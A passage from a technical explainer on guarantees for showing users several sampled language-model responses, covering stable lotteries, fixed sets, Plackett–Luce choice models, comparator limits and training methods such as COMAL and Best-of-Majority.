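A developer may not know how many responses a user will read. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) extends stable lotteries to a random number of draws $D$. One policy, fixed before $D$ is known, ensures that the challenger wins with probability at most the average of $1/(D+1)$. If half of users read one response and half read four, independently of their preferences, the challenger wins at most $(1/2 + 1/5)/2 = 35\%$ of the time, so the set's guarantee is 65%. For a policy designed for four draws, the previous bound gives only 50% here.

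The opponent may also show several responses. If it draws $\ell$ responses independently from one policy, the best general guarantee for $k$ responses is a win rate of $k/(k+\ell)$. Four responses therefore win against two at least two thirds of the time. If the opponent can coordinate its two responses, Cai and Zheng prove a guarantee of only 60% for four responses and leave open whether a better one is possible.

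### Fixed sets

A developer might prefer to show everyone the same set. The worst-case guarantee is then much weaker than with random draws, as it is for a single response. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) explains a recent proof that every population of rankings has a fixed set of five responses such that at most 46.5% of users prefer any one alternative to all five. With five random draws from $\pi^*$, the corresponding figure is 16.7%.

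A better proof could not close this gap, according to *A few good choices* (Nguyen, Song and Lin, 2025), the paper that first proved the result. In some populations, for every fixed set of five responses, there is another response that about a third of users prefer to all five. The lower figure for random draws is an average over sets, though, so an unlucky user can still see five responses that all miss the point.

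Choosing random responses jointly can work better than drawing them independently. In one example, many responses are arranged in a circle, and each user ranks them clockwise from a different starting point. Charikar, Tan and colleagues show that a random pair of opposite responses wins about 75% of comparisons, while two independent draws can guarantee only about 67%. Independent draws can also produce duplicates, which add nothing for a user with a fixed ranking. A method that chooses from a stored sample can replace a duplicate with another candidate.

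### What pairwise comparisons do not determine

These guarantees require more structure than general preferences have. Cai and Zheng assume that each user either ranks all the responses or has a Plackett–Luce preference, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two responses. Under Plackett–Luce, a user picks response $y$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is that user's reward for $y$. Different users can have different rankings or rewards, so majority cycles are still possible. The results also extend to other models in which each user assigns noisy utilities to the responses and picks the one with the highest utility.

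The running example does not fit these assumptions, because at least 10% of its users must individually have circular preferences. Such a user has no favourite among A, B and C, and the pairwise data do not show which one they would pick.

Pairwise data can be insufficient even when every user has a ranking. Compare two populations:

| Population | Every pairwise comparison | B and C together against A |
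|---|---|---|
| all six rankings equally common | 50–50 | win 66.7% |
| half rank A over B over C, half C over B over A | 50–50 | win 50% |

A perfect pairwise comparator gives identical answers for both populations. In the second, A and C together satisfy everyone and B is nobody's favourite, but no number of pairwise queries would reveal this.

Even the value of a duplicate response depends on the model of user choice. Suppose responses A and B tie on average. Cai and Zheng calculate that two copies of A beat B two thirds of the time if each copy gets its own random utility, but only half the time if the copies share one.

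A developer therefore needs a comparator that estimates how often each response is the favourite in a larger group. For two draws from 64 candidates, there are 41,664 triples to compare in addition to the 2,016 pairs. For four draws, there are 7.6 million groups of five. Modelling several types of user, each with its own reward model, takes less computation. With three types, 64 candidates need 192 scores, and the Plackett–Luce formula gives every set comparison. The result depends on whether the types and their sizes are right.

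### From trained policies to sampled responses

Cai and Zheng characterize policies that a developer would train, and report no experiments with language models. Training for several responses is also harder than training for one. With more than two players, there is no general proof that self-play reaches an equilibrium. Cai and Zheng show that any policy that simple gradient updates settle on is an equilibrium, but the updates may never settle.

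Standard no-regret algorithms, whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed response in hindsight, also have a proven guarantee. After on the order of $1/\delta^2$ rounds, picking a past round at random and drawing all $k$ responses from that round's policy comes within $\delta$ of $k/(k+1)$. For a language model, this requires storing every past version.

The November 2026 version of the paper shows how to keep only the latest policy. It treats the problem as a two-player game in which one player draws $k$ responses and the other draws $\ell$. If ties between copies are broken at random, the two players' gradients are exact opposites whenever they use the same policy. A single sequence of policies can therefore represent both players, and COMAL, the fine-tuning method described earlier, converges to a solution. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

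Some of these difficulties disappear when the policy is only a list of weights over 64 sampled responses. Past rounds are then easy to store, and averaging them is enough. A user with a ranking who rejects one draw with probability $z$ rejects all $k$ independent draws with probability $z^k$. This function is convex, so $k$ draws from the average policy are all rejected no more often than $k$ draws from a randomly chosen round. Shah also gives an approximation algorithm for a finite list of candidates with known rankings.

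What is missing is a bound that accounts for sampling and comparator error. Hosseini and colleagues provide one only for a single returned response. The closest result for several responses, by Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, assumes a true reward and exactly one best answer. Their method discards responses that are rare in the sample and submits the $k$ remaining ones with the highest scores. Its shortfall in reward is at most of order

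$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}{k}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the best answer, $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}$ its average error as defined earlier, and $C$ one divided by the best answer's probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The method needs roughly $C$ samples, and no method has a better rate. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the second term, but it does not reduce the first. For users who disagree about the best answer, the corresponding rate is unknown.

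The user's choice can also go wrong. Few people want to read nine answers, and Cai and Zheng suggest that a small auxiliary model could predict which one the user would pick. If its prediction is wrong 20% of the time, the guarantee falls from 90% for the set to 70% for the response the user reads.
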